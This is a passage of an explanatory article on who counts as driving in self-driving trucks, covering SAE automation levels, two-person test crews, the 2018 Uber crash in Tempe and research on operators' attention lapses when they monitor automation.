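# Is the Person in the Driver's Seat of a Self-Driving Truck Driving? Two-Person Crews, Lone Operators and Observers

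## What people do in the cab of a self-driving truck, and four meanings of driving

A self-driving truck is a heavy truck with sensors, computers and software that can steer, brake, accelerate and respond to traffic without a person's help. Companies in the United States have run such trucks on public highways with two people in the cab, with one, and with nobody. Companies and regulators have called the person in the driver's seat a safety driver, a test driver or an observer, and each title carries different duties. Whether that person is driving depends partly on those duties and partly on the meaning of "driving", which is not the same in engineering, traffic law and trucking regulation.

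Suppose a woman with a commercial driver's license (CDL), the US license for heavy trucks, sits in the driver's seat of the same truck from Dallas to Houston on three different days. On Monday her employer asks her to drive with the automation off, and she does. On Tuesday the automation steers and brakes, and she is instructed to watch the road the whole way and take over the instant something looks wrong. On Wednesday the automation steers and brakes again, but her employer tells her that she has no part in the driving and is there to observe the trip and help if the truck breaks down.

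A motorist who overtakes the truck sees a person behind the wheel on all three days. Even a camera inside the cab might show her much the same way on Tuesday and Wednesday, with her hands in her lap and her eyes ahead. The difference is visible only if the truck starts to drift toward the shoulder, when she has to grab the wheel on Tuesday but isn't expected to on Wednesday.

### The engineers' vocabulary

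Most technical terms in this field come from SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International is an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. The standard is voluntary, but regulators have adopted large parts of it, sometimes nearly word for word.

Its central term is the dynamic driving task, meaning the real-time work of driving, which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning maneuvers, and signaling to others with lights, horn or gestures. Choosing the destination, route and departure time is not part of the task, so a dispatcher who plans the trip to Houston performs none of it. The inclusion of watching the road matters for anyone whose whole job is to watch.

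An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can perform that entire task for as long as it is on. Cruise control that also keeps the truck in its lane does not qualify, because a person still has to do the rest. Every ADS today has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and times of day its maker designed it for. SAE International gives the example of a truck that runs only in daylight, on specified roads, between one seaport and a distribution center 30 miles away.

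Fallback is the response when the system fails or the truck reaches the edge of its design domain. Either a person takes over, or the truck comes to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state for when the trip cannot or should not continue. Ideally, the truck stops on a wide shoulder with its hazard lights flashing, but a truck stopped in its own lane can also qualify.

SAE International uses these terms to sort automation into six levels, according to what the system does and what it leaves to a person. At Level 0 a person does everything. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, but not both. A Level 5 system would be able to drive anywhere a competent person could. Arguments about trucks nearly always concern Levels 2, 3 and 4.

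At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, and a person, who remains the driver the entire time, does the rest. She watches for hazards, notices what the system has missed and corrects it immediately. The system cannot recognize or respond to some things on the road, and she can't count on a warning when one appears.

At Level 3 the system performs the whole dynamic driving task, including watching the road, and the person becomes a "fallback-ready user". She doesn't have to supervise, but she must be able to take over when the system alerts her, and the system must keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people notice without having to watch it. She must also respond to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst front tire that pulls the truck hard to one side, whether or not an alert comes.

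At Level 4 the system handles the fallback as well. If one of its computing modules fails, it switches to a backup and brings the truck to a minimal risk condition by itself. Everyone in the cab is a passenger, including the person in the driver's seat, who may be asleep. Some Level 4 systems cover only the highway part of a trip. In that case, the same person drives to the on-ramp, becomes a passenger, and becomes the driver again near the exit. If she ignores the prompt to resume driving, the system stops the truck. It may also delay handing over control when she asks for it, for instance in the middle of a tight curve.

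The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it intends the finished product to do, so the level doesn't measure how well a system performs. SAE International concedes that no set of tests could conclusively verify the assignment. A prototype can therefore count as Level 4 while it still makes mistakes that only a person catches. SAE International says it is incorrect to classify such a prototype as Level 2 just because a test driver has to supervise it.

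That is a sensible rule for classifying software, because otherwise the software's level would change whenever a company changed who sat in the cab. But a reader can't tell from the words "Level 4" in a press release whether the truck's safety depended on somebody's attention on the day described.

The rule also means that no role in J3016 properly fits the safety driver. SAE International lists five roles for people: driver, passenger, fallback-ready user, dispatcher of driverless vehicles, and remote assistant. Someone who supervises a Level 4 prototype is not a passenger, because a passenger has no role in operating the vehicle. She is not a fallback-ready user either, because that role exists only at Level 3 and allows the person to look away until an alert comes. "Driver" seems the closest fit, because watching the road and preparing to respond is part of the dynamic driving task, but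 at Level 4 the system is supposed to be doing all of that task. A companion document on testing prototypes, SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), fills the gap with the term "in-vehicle fallback test driver". "Safety driver" is the everyday name for the same job.

J3016 has problems beyond its poor fit with safety drivers. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how vehicle users, manufacturers and policymakers use the standard, and found that it does not match what they understand and need. They also concluded that a clearly better scheme would be hard to produce.

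### Who sits where

Truck developers have used five arrangements, which the table describes as they work while the automated system is on. The two-person crew and the lone safety driver are industry practices that no single written rule prescribes.

| In the cab | Who steers | Who watches the road | Who handles a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver and software technician | The system, until the safety driver takes over | The system and the safety driver, while the technician follows what the system perceives and plans | The safety driver, at once |
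| Safety driver alone | The system, until the safety driver takes over | The system and the safety driver | The safety driver, at once |
| Observer in the driver's seat | The system | The system | The system, by bringing the truck to a safe stop |
| Observer in the sleeper berth | The system | The system | The system, by bringing the truck to a safe stop |
| No one on board | The system | The system | The system, by bringing the truck to a safe stop; staff travel to the truck if it needs repair |

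In a crew of two, the software technician sits on the right and has no steering wheel, so taking over is the safety driver's job, as it is when the safety driver works alone.

The table's entries for an observer, which rest on the companies' own descriptions, are the same as those for an empty cab. When the developer Aurora moved its observer into the driver's seat in May 2025, its chief executive, Urmson (2025), wrote in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* that this person "will not operate the vehicle". Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) described someone who could intervene if needed. Both can be true, because a licensed person within reach of the brake pedal can press it whatever her instructions. The table records duties, and being able to step in is not the same as having a duty to stay alert enough to do so in time.

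Job titles are a poor guide to those duties. Aurora now sometimes carries a roadside-assistance worker in the back seat, and its spokeswoman told Transport Topics (*Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks*, 2026) that these employees are not observers. But they take no part in the driving, so they are observers as the table defines the term. Kodiak, a competitor, seems to use the word for someone much like a safety driver. A September 2026 notice in Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Kodiak's trucks were completing the Dallas–Houston run without a "safety observer" taking control, which suggests that the observer could have done so.

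SAE International calls a vehicle's operation driverless when nobody on board is a driver or a fallback-ready user, whether the vehicle is empty or occupied. A truck can therefore be driverless with a person sitting at the wheel, though most people who hear the word probably picture an empty seat.

People outside the truck can also take part in the trip. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the system information or advice when it meets something it cannot handle, for example by confirming from camera images that an object in the lane is an empty bag. The system continues to do all the driving. In remote driving, the distant person steers, brakes or performs the fallback in real time. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) classifies a driverless vehicle that relies on remote driving as Level 3 and one that relies on remote assistance as Level 4.

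### Four things "driving" can mean

The most literal meaning of driving is performing the dynamic driving task. The woman in the Dallas truck does all of that task on Monday and none of it on Wednesday. Tuesday is less clear, because the system steers and brakes while she and the system both watch the road, and watching is part of the task. Someone who thinks of driving as moving the wheel and pedals will say she isn't driving on Tuesday, but someone who reads the SAE definition closely could say she is doing part of the task.

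Driving can also mean supervising, with a duty to take over. The plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* gives this test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." The guide applies it to features that assist a driver, but it suits the safety driver of a prototype equally well. The test depends on what others expect of her, not on what she does. SAE International treats roles the same way, so a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Likewise, a safety driver who spends twenty minutes on her phone is still the safety driver, but she is doing the job badly and leaving a truck that may need supervision without any.

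Another meaning comes from traffic law, where the driver is the person or company that a statute or regulation treats as the driver. Lawmakers can give that status to whomever they choose, including someone who does not steer. SAE International warns that "driver" and "operate" may mean something different in law than in its technical definitions. For example, California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* uses "driver" only for someone who drives or physically controls the vehicle while it is not in autonomous mode, and has a separate term, "autonomous vehicle test driver", for the person who supervises from the driver's seat.

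Finally, a person can be driving under the hours-of-service rules, the federal limits on how long truck drivers may drive and work before resting. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucking, gave a preliminary view in *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2019). It would count time at the controls of an automated truck as driving, and time spent working without responsibility for taking control as on duty but not driving. The limits exist to prevent fatigue, so it makes some sense for them to cover a person who must stay alert even if she never turns the wheel.

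Suppose she supervises the system for all 240 miles of Tuesday's trip and never touches the controls. On the FMCSA's preliminary view, she has been driving the whole way, and those hours count against her permitted driving time. If she had spent the same hours supervising a test truck in California, she would have been a test driver, but while the system was on she would not have been a "driver" as the state's testing rules define the word.

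Wednesday is harder to classify. She neither performs the driving task nor supervises it, so she is not driving under the first two meanings. The FMCSA's 2019 wording, however, can be read either way. She is in the driver's seat, which the agency mentioned as one way of being at the controls, but she has no responsibility for taking control, which it gave as the mark of time that is not driving. If she made the same trip in the sleeper berth, this conflict would go away, even though her part in the driving would be the same.

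## How a two-person test crew works

*Inside the Cab of an Autonomous Truck* (Park, 2020) is one of the most detailed accounts of how a safety driver and a software technician share a cab. Park interviewed staff at two developers, TuSimple and Waymo Via, the trucking arm of the self-driving car company Waymo. Waymo put its trucking work aside in 2023 to concentrate on robotaxis. TuSimple began to close its American operations at the end of that year, and later renamed itself CreateAI and turned to animation and video games. Before that, its Chinese arm had sent a truck about 62 kilometers through a port area with no one on board, as Heavy Duty Trucking reported. Both programs have ended, but crews at other companies have split the job in similar ways.

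### A test day in 2020

At Waymo the day began with a briefing on the work ahead and the notes from the previous day's debrief. Overnight, engineers had compared the full data and video log of the truck's last trip with the driver's observations. For example, if the truck had changed lanes to avoid a car on the shoulder when the driver would have stayed in the lane, the technician flagged the difference immediately, engineers studied it that night, and a group of drivers and engineers discussed it in the morning. If the engineers changed the software in response, the driver heard about it before starting work.

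The driver then carried out the pre-trip inspection that every CDL holder must do, and cleaned and checked the cameras, the lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and the other sensors. Meanwhile, the technician checked the computer systems. This work could take several hours. After the run there was a debrief, and the notes from it went into the next morning's briefing.

Some days involved no automated driving on public roads. Waymo had a 91-acre test site in Atwater, California, where staff tested the software on unusual situations, such as a person lying flat on a skateboard. TuSimple also did what it called shadow testing, in which the driver drove by hand while the software computed what it would have done. Engineers then compared the software's decisions with the driver's. The person in the left seat was fully driving during these tests, even though the system was running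 the whole time.

### "Left corner pocket"

When the system is driving, the driver watches the road through the windshield and mirrors. The technician, who at Waymo usually had no CDL, watches a computer-generated picture of the truck's surroundings on a laptop and reads out what the system detects and what it is about to do. They talk to check whether the picture on the screen matches the road.

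TuSimple's chief product officer, Chuck Price, gave Park an example. The technician says "left corner pocket", which means the system has detected a vehicle at the truck's left rear corner. The driver checks the mirror and, if the vehicle is there, confirms it. If the driver sees no vehicle, or sees one the technician hasn't called out, the system has made an error. The driver then knows about it before the truck acts on it, for instance by moving into an occupied lane.

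Price, a pilot, took the method from aviation. In an airliner, one pilot flies while the other calls out altitude, heading and airspeed in set phrases, so that neither has to work out what the other means. TuSimple copied the shorthand, the spoken confirmation and the single chain of command. Airlines still call one of the two people in the cockpit the "pilot flying" even though the autopilot is on for most of a typical flight, which has some bearing on whether the truck driver is driving.

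At TuSimple the driver was in command. Price said that the technician "makes only recommendations" and must not give the driver orders, because having one decision-maker reduces confusion. Park also reported that either person could end automated driving by saying "disengage", at which point the driver took manual control. This is probably compatible with the driver being in command, since the technician has no controls and says the word as a signal to the driver, who alone decides what the truck does next.

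*Behind the Scenes at Torc Robotics* (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2021) describes a reporter's ride out of Albuquerque with a two-person crew from Torc, a self-driving subsidiary of Daimler Truck. Paul, the driver, and Garren, a technician whose title was "safety conductor", settled doubtful situations together, usually with a yes or a no. Torc's rules required a human to drive past any stalled vehicle in the adjacent lane. When a broken-down semi came into view, the two men compared what they saw, agreed that it was two lanes over, and left the system on.

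Paul kept his hands on the wheel throughout, and any definite movement of the wheel, brake or accelerator gave him control of the truck at once. Where safety drivers kept their hands depended on the employer. WBUR (2022) reported that at TuSimple, the driver Randy Redwine pushed a button at the start of a 60-mile trip and took his hands off the wheel, while an engineer in the passenger seat read the incoming data.

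Kodiak has tried to stop its drivers from looking at the technician's screen. *Building a safety culture*, an undated post by Espinosa, the company's truck operations manager, describes a screen protector that hides the display from the left seat. A dashboard light and a set of sounds tell the driver whether the system is on. The technician, whom Kodiak calls a system operator, checks the screen against the road. If the software hasn't identified a vehicle ahead, the technician warns the driver to get ready.

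Conversation takes time, which limits its use as a safeguard. A truck at 65 miles per hour covers about 95 feet every second, so it travels about 190 feet during a two-second call and reply. That delay is fine when the call is about a car sitting in the left corner pocket, but in a sudden emergency the driver has to act without waiting for anybody.

### Waiting to see what the truck will do

Drivers say the hardest part of the job is holding back. Jon Rainwater, who trained Waymo's test drivers, described a car coming up fast from behind, perhaps about to cut in front of the truck to reach an exit. The technician follows it on the screen while Rainwater watches it in the mirrors, with his hands resting lightly on the wheel and his foot over the brake. His instinct might be to slow down and give the car room, but he waits because the test is meant to show how the system handles the situation.

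He has to step in soon enough to avoid a possible crash, but if he does so too early, the engineers learn little about what the software would have done. TuSimple reduced how often this choice came up by generally breaking off a test when someone nearby was driving badly. It reasoned that a busy public highway is the wrong place to find out how the software handles a distracted motorist.

A second person takes over some of the driver's work but doesn't remove this conflict. Somebody has to write down what happened, monitor the software's plans and flag disagreements for the engineers, and a driver who did all that alone would have to look away from the road.

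### Logged as driving, mostly watching

Whenever the truck was moving, TuSimple's driver logged in as "driving" on its electronic logging device, which records a trucker's working hours. Price estimated that the driver spent about 90% of that time observing and the rest steering and changing gear.

Ruben Cardenas, a safety driver at the developer Plus, gave a similar proportion in *What's it like from the pilot seat of an autonomous truck?* (Cannon, 2021), where he estimated that he drove manually less than 10% of the time. Both figures are estimates by company staff, and neither man was describing a truck that could run with nobody in the cab. Cardenas called the version of the product then on sale a driver-assist feature, and SAE International counts the user of such a feature as the driver throughout.

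Park said TuSimple chose the log entry "for compliance purposes", so the entry reflects how the company read the rules on working hours and doesn't settle what the person was doing. Price saw watching as active work in which the driver keeps deciding whether to let the truck carry on. Rainwater said he was "constantly and highly engaged". Paul at Torc found the work physically and mentally demanding, and said he had to stay "focused on the drive the entire time without actually doing anything".

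Aurora's head of strategic communications, Jake Martin, described the job differently in 2025, shortly before the company's first freight run without its "vehicle operator". He told Government Technology that the person in the front seat "typically has a limited role anyway". Both descriptions can be accurate, since a driver may seldom take over and still have to pay attention all day. The companies also needed to show different things. In 2020, two years after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver looked at a phone, developers wanted the public to know how closely their crews watched, whereas Aurora in 2025 was about to remove the operator.

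### Choosing and training the driver

TuSimple and Waymo both told Park that they turned down 80 to 90% of applicants, including people with 10 or 20 years of experience. Besides a clean record, the companies wanted drivers who followed instructions, drove consistently and could talk to engineers in engineering terms. Price said that anyone who weaves in and out of traffic would not become a TuSimple driver. He had a technical reason to be strict, because the company was using its drivers' behavior to teach the software how to drive.

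Training focused on taking over from the system. Rainwater explained that people don't automatically react when someone else is at the controls, so Waymo started its recruits in cars on a closed track and introduced faults, such as a sudden pull to the right. With practice, they learned to correct the car in a split second. TuSimple also introduced faults on a track and dropped candidates who didn't immediately notice that something was wrong with the vehicle. The company usually took six months or more to trust a driver in the left seat with the system on.

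TuSimple also encouraged Pima Community College in Tucson to set up a certificate course for test drivers. The college had expected to teach diesel technology but changed its plan when TuSimple asked for better writing and speaking skills, because the drivers would document what the truck did and explain it to engineers. Twelve students had enrolled by September 2020. Around the same time, an advertisement for Waymo's test drivers in Dallas offered a starting wage of $29 an hour.

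Other developers have made similar demands. Kodiak asks for at least three years of commercial driving experience and fires drivers who touch a phone at the wheel. It fills both seats only with its own employees, whereas Waymo found its drivers through a contractor, Transdev. Torc's vice president of fleet operations told FleetOwner that most of the company's test drivers had driven more than a million safe miles.

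All of this information comes from the companies, which had an incentive to appear careful. A high rejection rate measures how selective an employer is, and a million safe miles measures how well someone drives a truck by hand, but neither measures how quickly that person notices a software error after three uneventful hours. The track exercises come closer to testing that skill, although a recruit on a test track presumably expects something to go wrong.

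### What the guidance asks for

Park found few rules on who may sit in the driver's seat of a test truck, beyond those that apply to any heavy truck. Developers have had voluntary guidance instead, some of which recommends a crew of two.

The U.S. Department of Transportation described two stages of road testing in *Preparing for the Future of Transportation* (2018), generally known as AV 3.0. In early road testing, the safety driver is the main protection against a crash, and an employee who works on the software is usually in the vehicle too. In expanded road testing, the software is nearly complete and most of the truck's own fallback functions are in place, so the safety driver becomes the second line of defense and "may be the only person in the vehicle". The Department let each developer decide when to move from one stage to the next.

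The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019) recommends at least two people on board during early-stage testing, so that the driver can concentrate on safety while the crew as a whole keeps track of the systems and surroundings. Each person should have defined tasks and feel free to raise concerns. The consortium is an industry body whose core members in 2023 included Aurora, Torc and Waymo, according to AutoVision News (2023), so this is largely advice from developers to other developers.

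The consortium also suggests a 15-minute break for every two hours of automated driving. It rules out eating, smoking, headphones and personal phones, and would limit conversation to operating the vehicle safely. It says companies should monitor the driver's alertness and never deliberately introduce faults on public roads. It wants recruits who like new technology but expect it to fail.

The consortium uses "early-stage" to mean the demonstration of a prototype in its real operating environment. This gives developers a lot of discretion over when the stage ends and the advice about two people no longer applies.

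The consortium's guidance and the companies' practice don't quite agree on what the test driver's job covers. The consortium gives the driver a "sole responsibility", the safe operation of the vehicle while the system drives. Waymo asked Park to avoid the term "safety driver" because the job was wider than that, and Park agreed that preventing a disaster was only a small part of it. The consortium's version is the safer one to aim for, but it is hard to see how a company could fully follow it if the same person is also there to let the software run and see what it can do.

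In December 2020 SAE International added the consortium's advice to J3018, its own guidance on road testing, and raised it from an information report to a recommended practice. J3018 advises companies to pair novice testers with experienced ones so that the novices learn how to react in different situations. This training is a reason to have two people in a cab even if nobody needs to watch a screen.

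### Crews in 2025 and 2026

Waabi has the plainest two-person rule among the developers testing in Texas, where companies give the state a plan telling police and firefighters how to deal with their vehicles. Waabi's *First Responder Interaction Plan*, dated March 2026, calls for at least two people in the cab during supervised testing. A "vehicle operator" with a CDL sits in the driver's seat, able to take back control at any time, and a "fleet specialist" in the passenger seat monitors the system "for engineering feedback".

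Torc's written crew requirements have loosened. Transport Topics' *Torc Lays Out Road Map to Autonomous Truck Launch in 2027*, which appears to date from 2023, reported that Torc's trucks had both a safety driver and a safety conductor in all public-road testing. Under Torc's *ADS Equipped Freightliner Cascadia First Responder Interaction Plan*, for trucks from 2024 onward, a safety driver is always present but other crew members "may be present". The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still listed that plan in February. By July, under Torc's *First Responder Quick Reference* (2026), support staff could be in the cab, on foot near the truck or in an escort vehicle. These documents don't prove that Torc has tested with a lone safety driver, but its plan would allow it.

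For the other developers the evidence is thinner:

- Kodiak's operations manager wrote in his undated post that the company used two-person teams "like most companies in the industry". In August 2026 California gave Kodiak a permit to test heavy trucks with a safety driver aboard, as reported in AutoTechInsight's *Kodiak AI receives California DMV permit to test heavy-duty autonomous vehicles*, but that leaves open whether anyone sits in the other seat.
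- Aurora has advertised for specialists to "pilot and copilot" its test vehicles, which points to crews of two, at least for some tests.
- Bot Auto's *First Responder Interaction Plan* has a "safety driver mode" in which the driver can switch the system off with a light press of the brake, a quick turn of the wheel or any of three buttons. One person can do all of that, and the plan gives no crew size.
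- Plus sent Cardenas out with a senior engineer for more than 60,000 miles during the pandemic, but that is too long ago to settle how it crews its trucks now.

The government's AV 3.0 gives a clearer reason for dropping to one person than any developer has: less depends on the people in the cab once the software has matured and the truck can handle most of its own failures. A company would presumably also save a salary on every truck.

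Whether removing the second person makes testing less safe depends on what that person was there to do. Waabi describes its fleet specialist as a source of engineering feedback, so that seat could be left empty without much loss once the engineers have less to learn from each trip. Kodiak's system operator warns the driver about vehicles the software has missed, and Garren at Torc served as an extra pair of eyes. Taking either of them out removes a safeguard, and also a colleague whose constant questions the driver had to answer. The technician is likely to leave when the driver has the least to do, and the Department and the consortium both warned that staying vigilant gets harder as interventions become rarer.

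## One person on watch and the problem of attention

The best-documented case of a developer removing the second person from a test vehicle is Uber's, though it involved cars rather than trucks. Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in its self-driving Volvo SUVs. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other sat on the right with a laptop, followed the car's planned path and noted anything unusual. Uber then gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. The company said a new tablet interface often made the second person unnecessary, the Pittsburgh radio station WESA reported. Some employees had safety concerns about the change, according to New York Times reporting that Fortune (2018) summarized.

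About five months later, on March 18, 2018, one of these SUVs killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and does not assign legal blame.

### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 on a Sunday night, the SUV hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been traveling at about 45 mph. The automated system had been driving for 19 minutes. The operator was alone in the car, and her phone was streaming a television show. Arizona prosecutors later charged her over the death.

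| Seconds before impact | What the system did | Where the operator looked |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Had not yet detected the woman | Down, toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle outside the SUV's path | Down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the SUV's path | Down |
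| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the SUV's lane, and planned to steer around her | Down |
| 1.2 | Recognized an emergency and began a one-second hold on braking | Down, then up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Ended the hold, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | At the road |
| 0.02 | Switched off when the operator turned the wheel | At the road |

The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

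The system detected something in the road early enough, but it never correctly predicted the pedestrian's path. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Uber's designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators encountered them routinely.

Uber deliberately included the one-second hold because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The hold gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when it began. By the time it ended, the braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to reduce the force of one. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the automated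 system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its factory system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

This left the operator's attention as the main protection. But while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap before the crash. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

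The operator had four traffic violations in the ten years before the crash, the latest for speeding in April 2016, but no reportable crashes. At Uber, she had completed a three-week training program and driven the route 73 times with the system on. The company had never reprimanded her and had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The investigators ruled out fatigue and found no sign that alcohol or drugs had impaired her.

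The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all of them to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless somebody reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. It retrained nine and fired nine.

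Uber also encouraged operators to report one another, but once it had them drive alone, nobody else was in the car to report them.

The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator had increased the demands on the first and taken away a layer of protection. It said a second person could spot hazards and also serve as a reminder to the driver of her responsibilities. The reminder probably mattered more in this case. An attentive person could have seen the pedestrian about 3.9 seconds before impact, when the SUV came out of a curve, and full braking had to begin within the next 1.9 seconds to stop short of her. In that time, a colleague would have had to notice the pedestrian and shout, and the driver would have had to look up, understand and brake. That might just have been possible, but it seems more likely that the operator would not have watched television for half an hour with a colleague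 beside her.

When Uber resumed road testing in December 2018, it put two people back in the car and called both "mission specialists". The one in the driver's seat had only to watch the road and take over in an emergency, while the other took notes and also kept watch. A new camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also changed the software, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and limited its tests to a one-mile loop at 25 mph. Because Uber made these changes together, no one could tell from the later record how much the second person contributed.

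Unlike a truck's operator, the operator of this SUV needed no CDL, and she was driving on city streets. A truck on an interstate highway encounters few pedestrians, but it goes faster and needs more road to stop. We can also learn little about another company's truck from Uber's decisions about braking. But both jobs involve watching a system that seldom needs help, and in both the employer chooses who checks that the operator is watching.

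At 65 mph, or about 95 feet a second, a truck travels about 380 feet during a four-second glance away from the road, which is longer than a football field. During a look as long as the operator's 26.5 seconds, it would travel nearly half a mile.

### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

People who watch for rare events get worse at noticing them over time, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* describes one explanation, that too little work leaves the watcher underaroused. If this is right, automation that takes over part of the driving removes some of the work that kept the driver alert.

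Automation complacency has a different source. It means paying too little attention to an automated system, usually because the system rarely fails. A driver who has watched the software complete a thousand lane changes has good reason to expect it to complete the next one, so she checks less carefully. The NTSB cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. As the software improves, then, the driver tends to supervise it less well. A break may restore her vigilance, but she will probably trust the software just as much when she returns.

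Google met both problems in 2012 and 2013, when its self-driving project, which later became Waymo, let employees from other parts of the company use cars that could drive themselves on freeways. The employees had two hours of training and knew that the system was experimental, that they had to monitor it and that a camera was recording them. Some of them slept at the wheel for extended periods anyway. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, reports that every participant had shown clear inattention by the end, and that there was incautious behavior in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes, against 11% of those shorter than 15 minutes.

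Those percentages overstate how fast attention falls, because a longer session also gives a person more time to lapse. If the chance of a lapse stayed at 11% in every quarter of an hour, about 37% of hour-long sessions would contain one. The extra time is a weaker explanation for the drivers who fell asleep.

The Google employees were not professional safety drivers, but safety drivers' attention can lapse too. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) followed seven safety drivers over repeated laps and rated their attention on each. All seven had regular attention on the first lap, but only two kept it up throughout. Four alternated between regular and low attention, and one dropped to low attention and stayed there. The paper suggests that the drivers had gained confidence in their vehicles.

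Seven people are too few to show how common each pattern is. But a supervisor who rode along for the first lap would have passed all seven, so developers may not be able to pick out good watchers with a short driving test.

Evidence on truck drivers is mixed. Truck drivers have reported more sleepiness when automation handled the steering and speed in a platoon, a convoy in which each truck automatically follows the one ahead. But long-haul drivers on real roads have shown less fatigue with driver-assistance systems than without them, possibly because professionals adapt to such systems better than ordinary motorists. Those drivers used assistance features and were not supervising a prototype that steers for hours, so the result may not apply to safety drivers. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that truckers will respond to automation as people in cars and simulators have.

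A person who looks back at the road has to work out what is there, where it is going and whether the system is already dealing with it before she is ready to act. In Tempe, the operator first moved the wheel about a second after looking up, too late to prevent the collision. *When Context Dominates* (2026) summarizes earlier evidence that long periods of passive monitoring slow a driver's takeover and raise the risk of a crash when the automation fails.

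Recovery takes much longer after sleep. Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues (2025) let nine people nap in a driving simulator during 33 test drives and measured the time from an alarm until they switched off the automated mode. The average was a minute and a half, in which a truck at 65 mph would travel more than a mile and a half. The longest was about three and a half minutes. Nobody had asked the drivers to hurry, so they could have been faster. Such delays are acceptable in a Level 4 truck that can wait for its driver to wake up, but a safety driver who has dozed off can't protect against an error that needs a response in two seconds.

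### What a second watcher adds

A second person on watch could catch hazards that the first misses. As an illustration, if each person misses a hazard 10% of the time and their lapses are independent, both will miss it only 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10), a tenth as often as either would alone.

Two people in a cab are not fully independent, though. They sit through the same monotonous hours, face the same low sun and have seen the same software perform well all week. Suppose each person misses 10% of hazards, and 30% of those lapses come from a shared cause that affects both at once. They will then both miss a hazard about 3.5% of the time, which is 3% from the shared cause plus about 0.5% (0.07 × 0.07) from separate lapses that coincide. Adding the second person would reduce missed hazards by a factor of just under three, rather than the factor of ten expected if their lapses were independent.

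The calculation also depends on each person watching as carefully in company as alone. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested this in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* in 2016. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a computer simulation of a chemical plant for about 48 minutes. Their tasks included checking an automated process against the raw data up to 144 times. Some participants were solely responsible for this check, while others understood that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same process and that only the team's result would count.

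Those working alone made an average of 112 full checks, and those with a partner made 85. Checking also declined slightly over the session among people with a partner, while it rose a little among those working alone. Psychologists call this reduced effort in groups "social loafing". When the researchers counted a check by either partner, the pairs covered 125 of the 144 cases, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. Two people checking independently, each as often as the lone workers did, would have covered about 137.

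The automation never failed in that experiment, but it did in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), where people who shared the job found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone. Again, the pair did no better than one person. With a 25% loss, someone in the illustrative example who catches 90% of hazards alone would catch 67.5% with a partner. Even if their lapses were independent, two such people would both miss 10.6% of hazards, slightly more than the 10% one person would miss alone.

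But the 2018 experiments also tested a remedy. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, each monitored about as well as someone working alone, and the pair together did better than one person.

These were laboratory tasks, and a truck crew works differently. In the 2016 experiment, the partners did identical jobs on either side of a partition and were not allowed to talk. On a truck, the software technician watches the screen while the driver watches the road, and at some companies they compare the two aloud all day. A technician who calls out a car and gets no answer learns at once that the driver's attention has slipped. This probably makes loafing harder, because each notices when the other goes quiet.

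The two-watcher calculation fits only some crews, because the second person is not always a full second watcher. A technician who looks only at the screen cannot see an object that the sensors have missed, and an employee who is there to collect engineering feedback may not be watching for hazards at all. Either may still deter the driver from picking up a phone.

### Cameras, breaks and rotation

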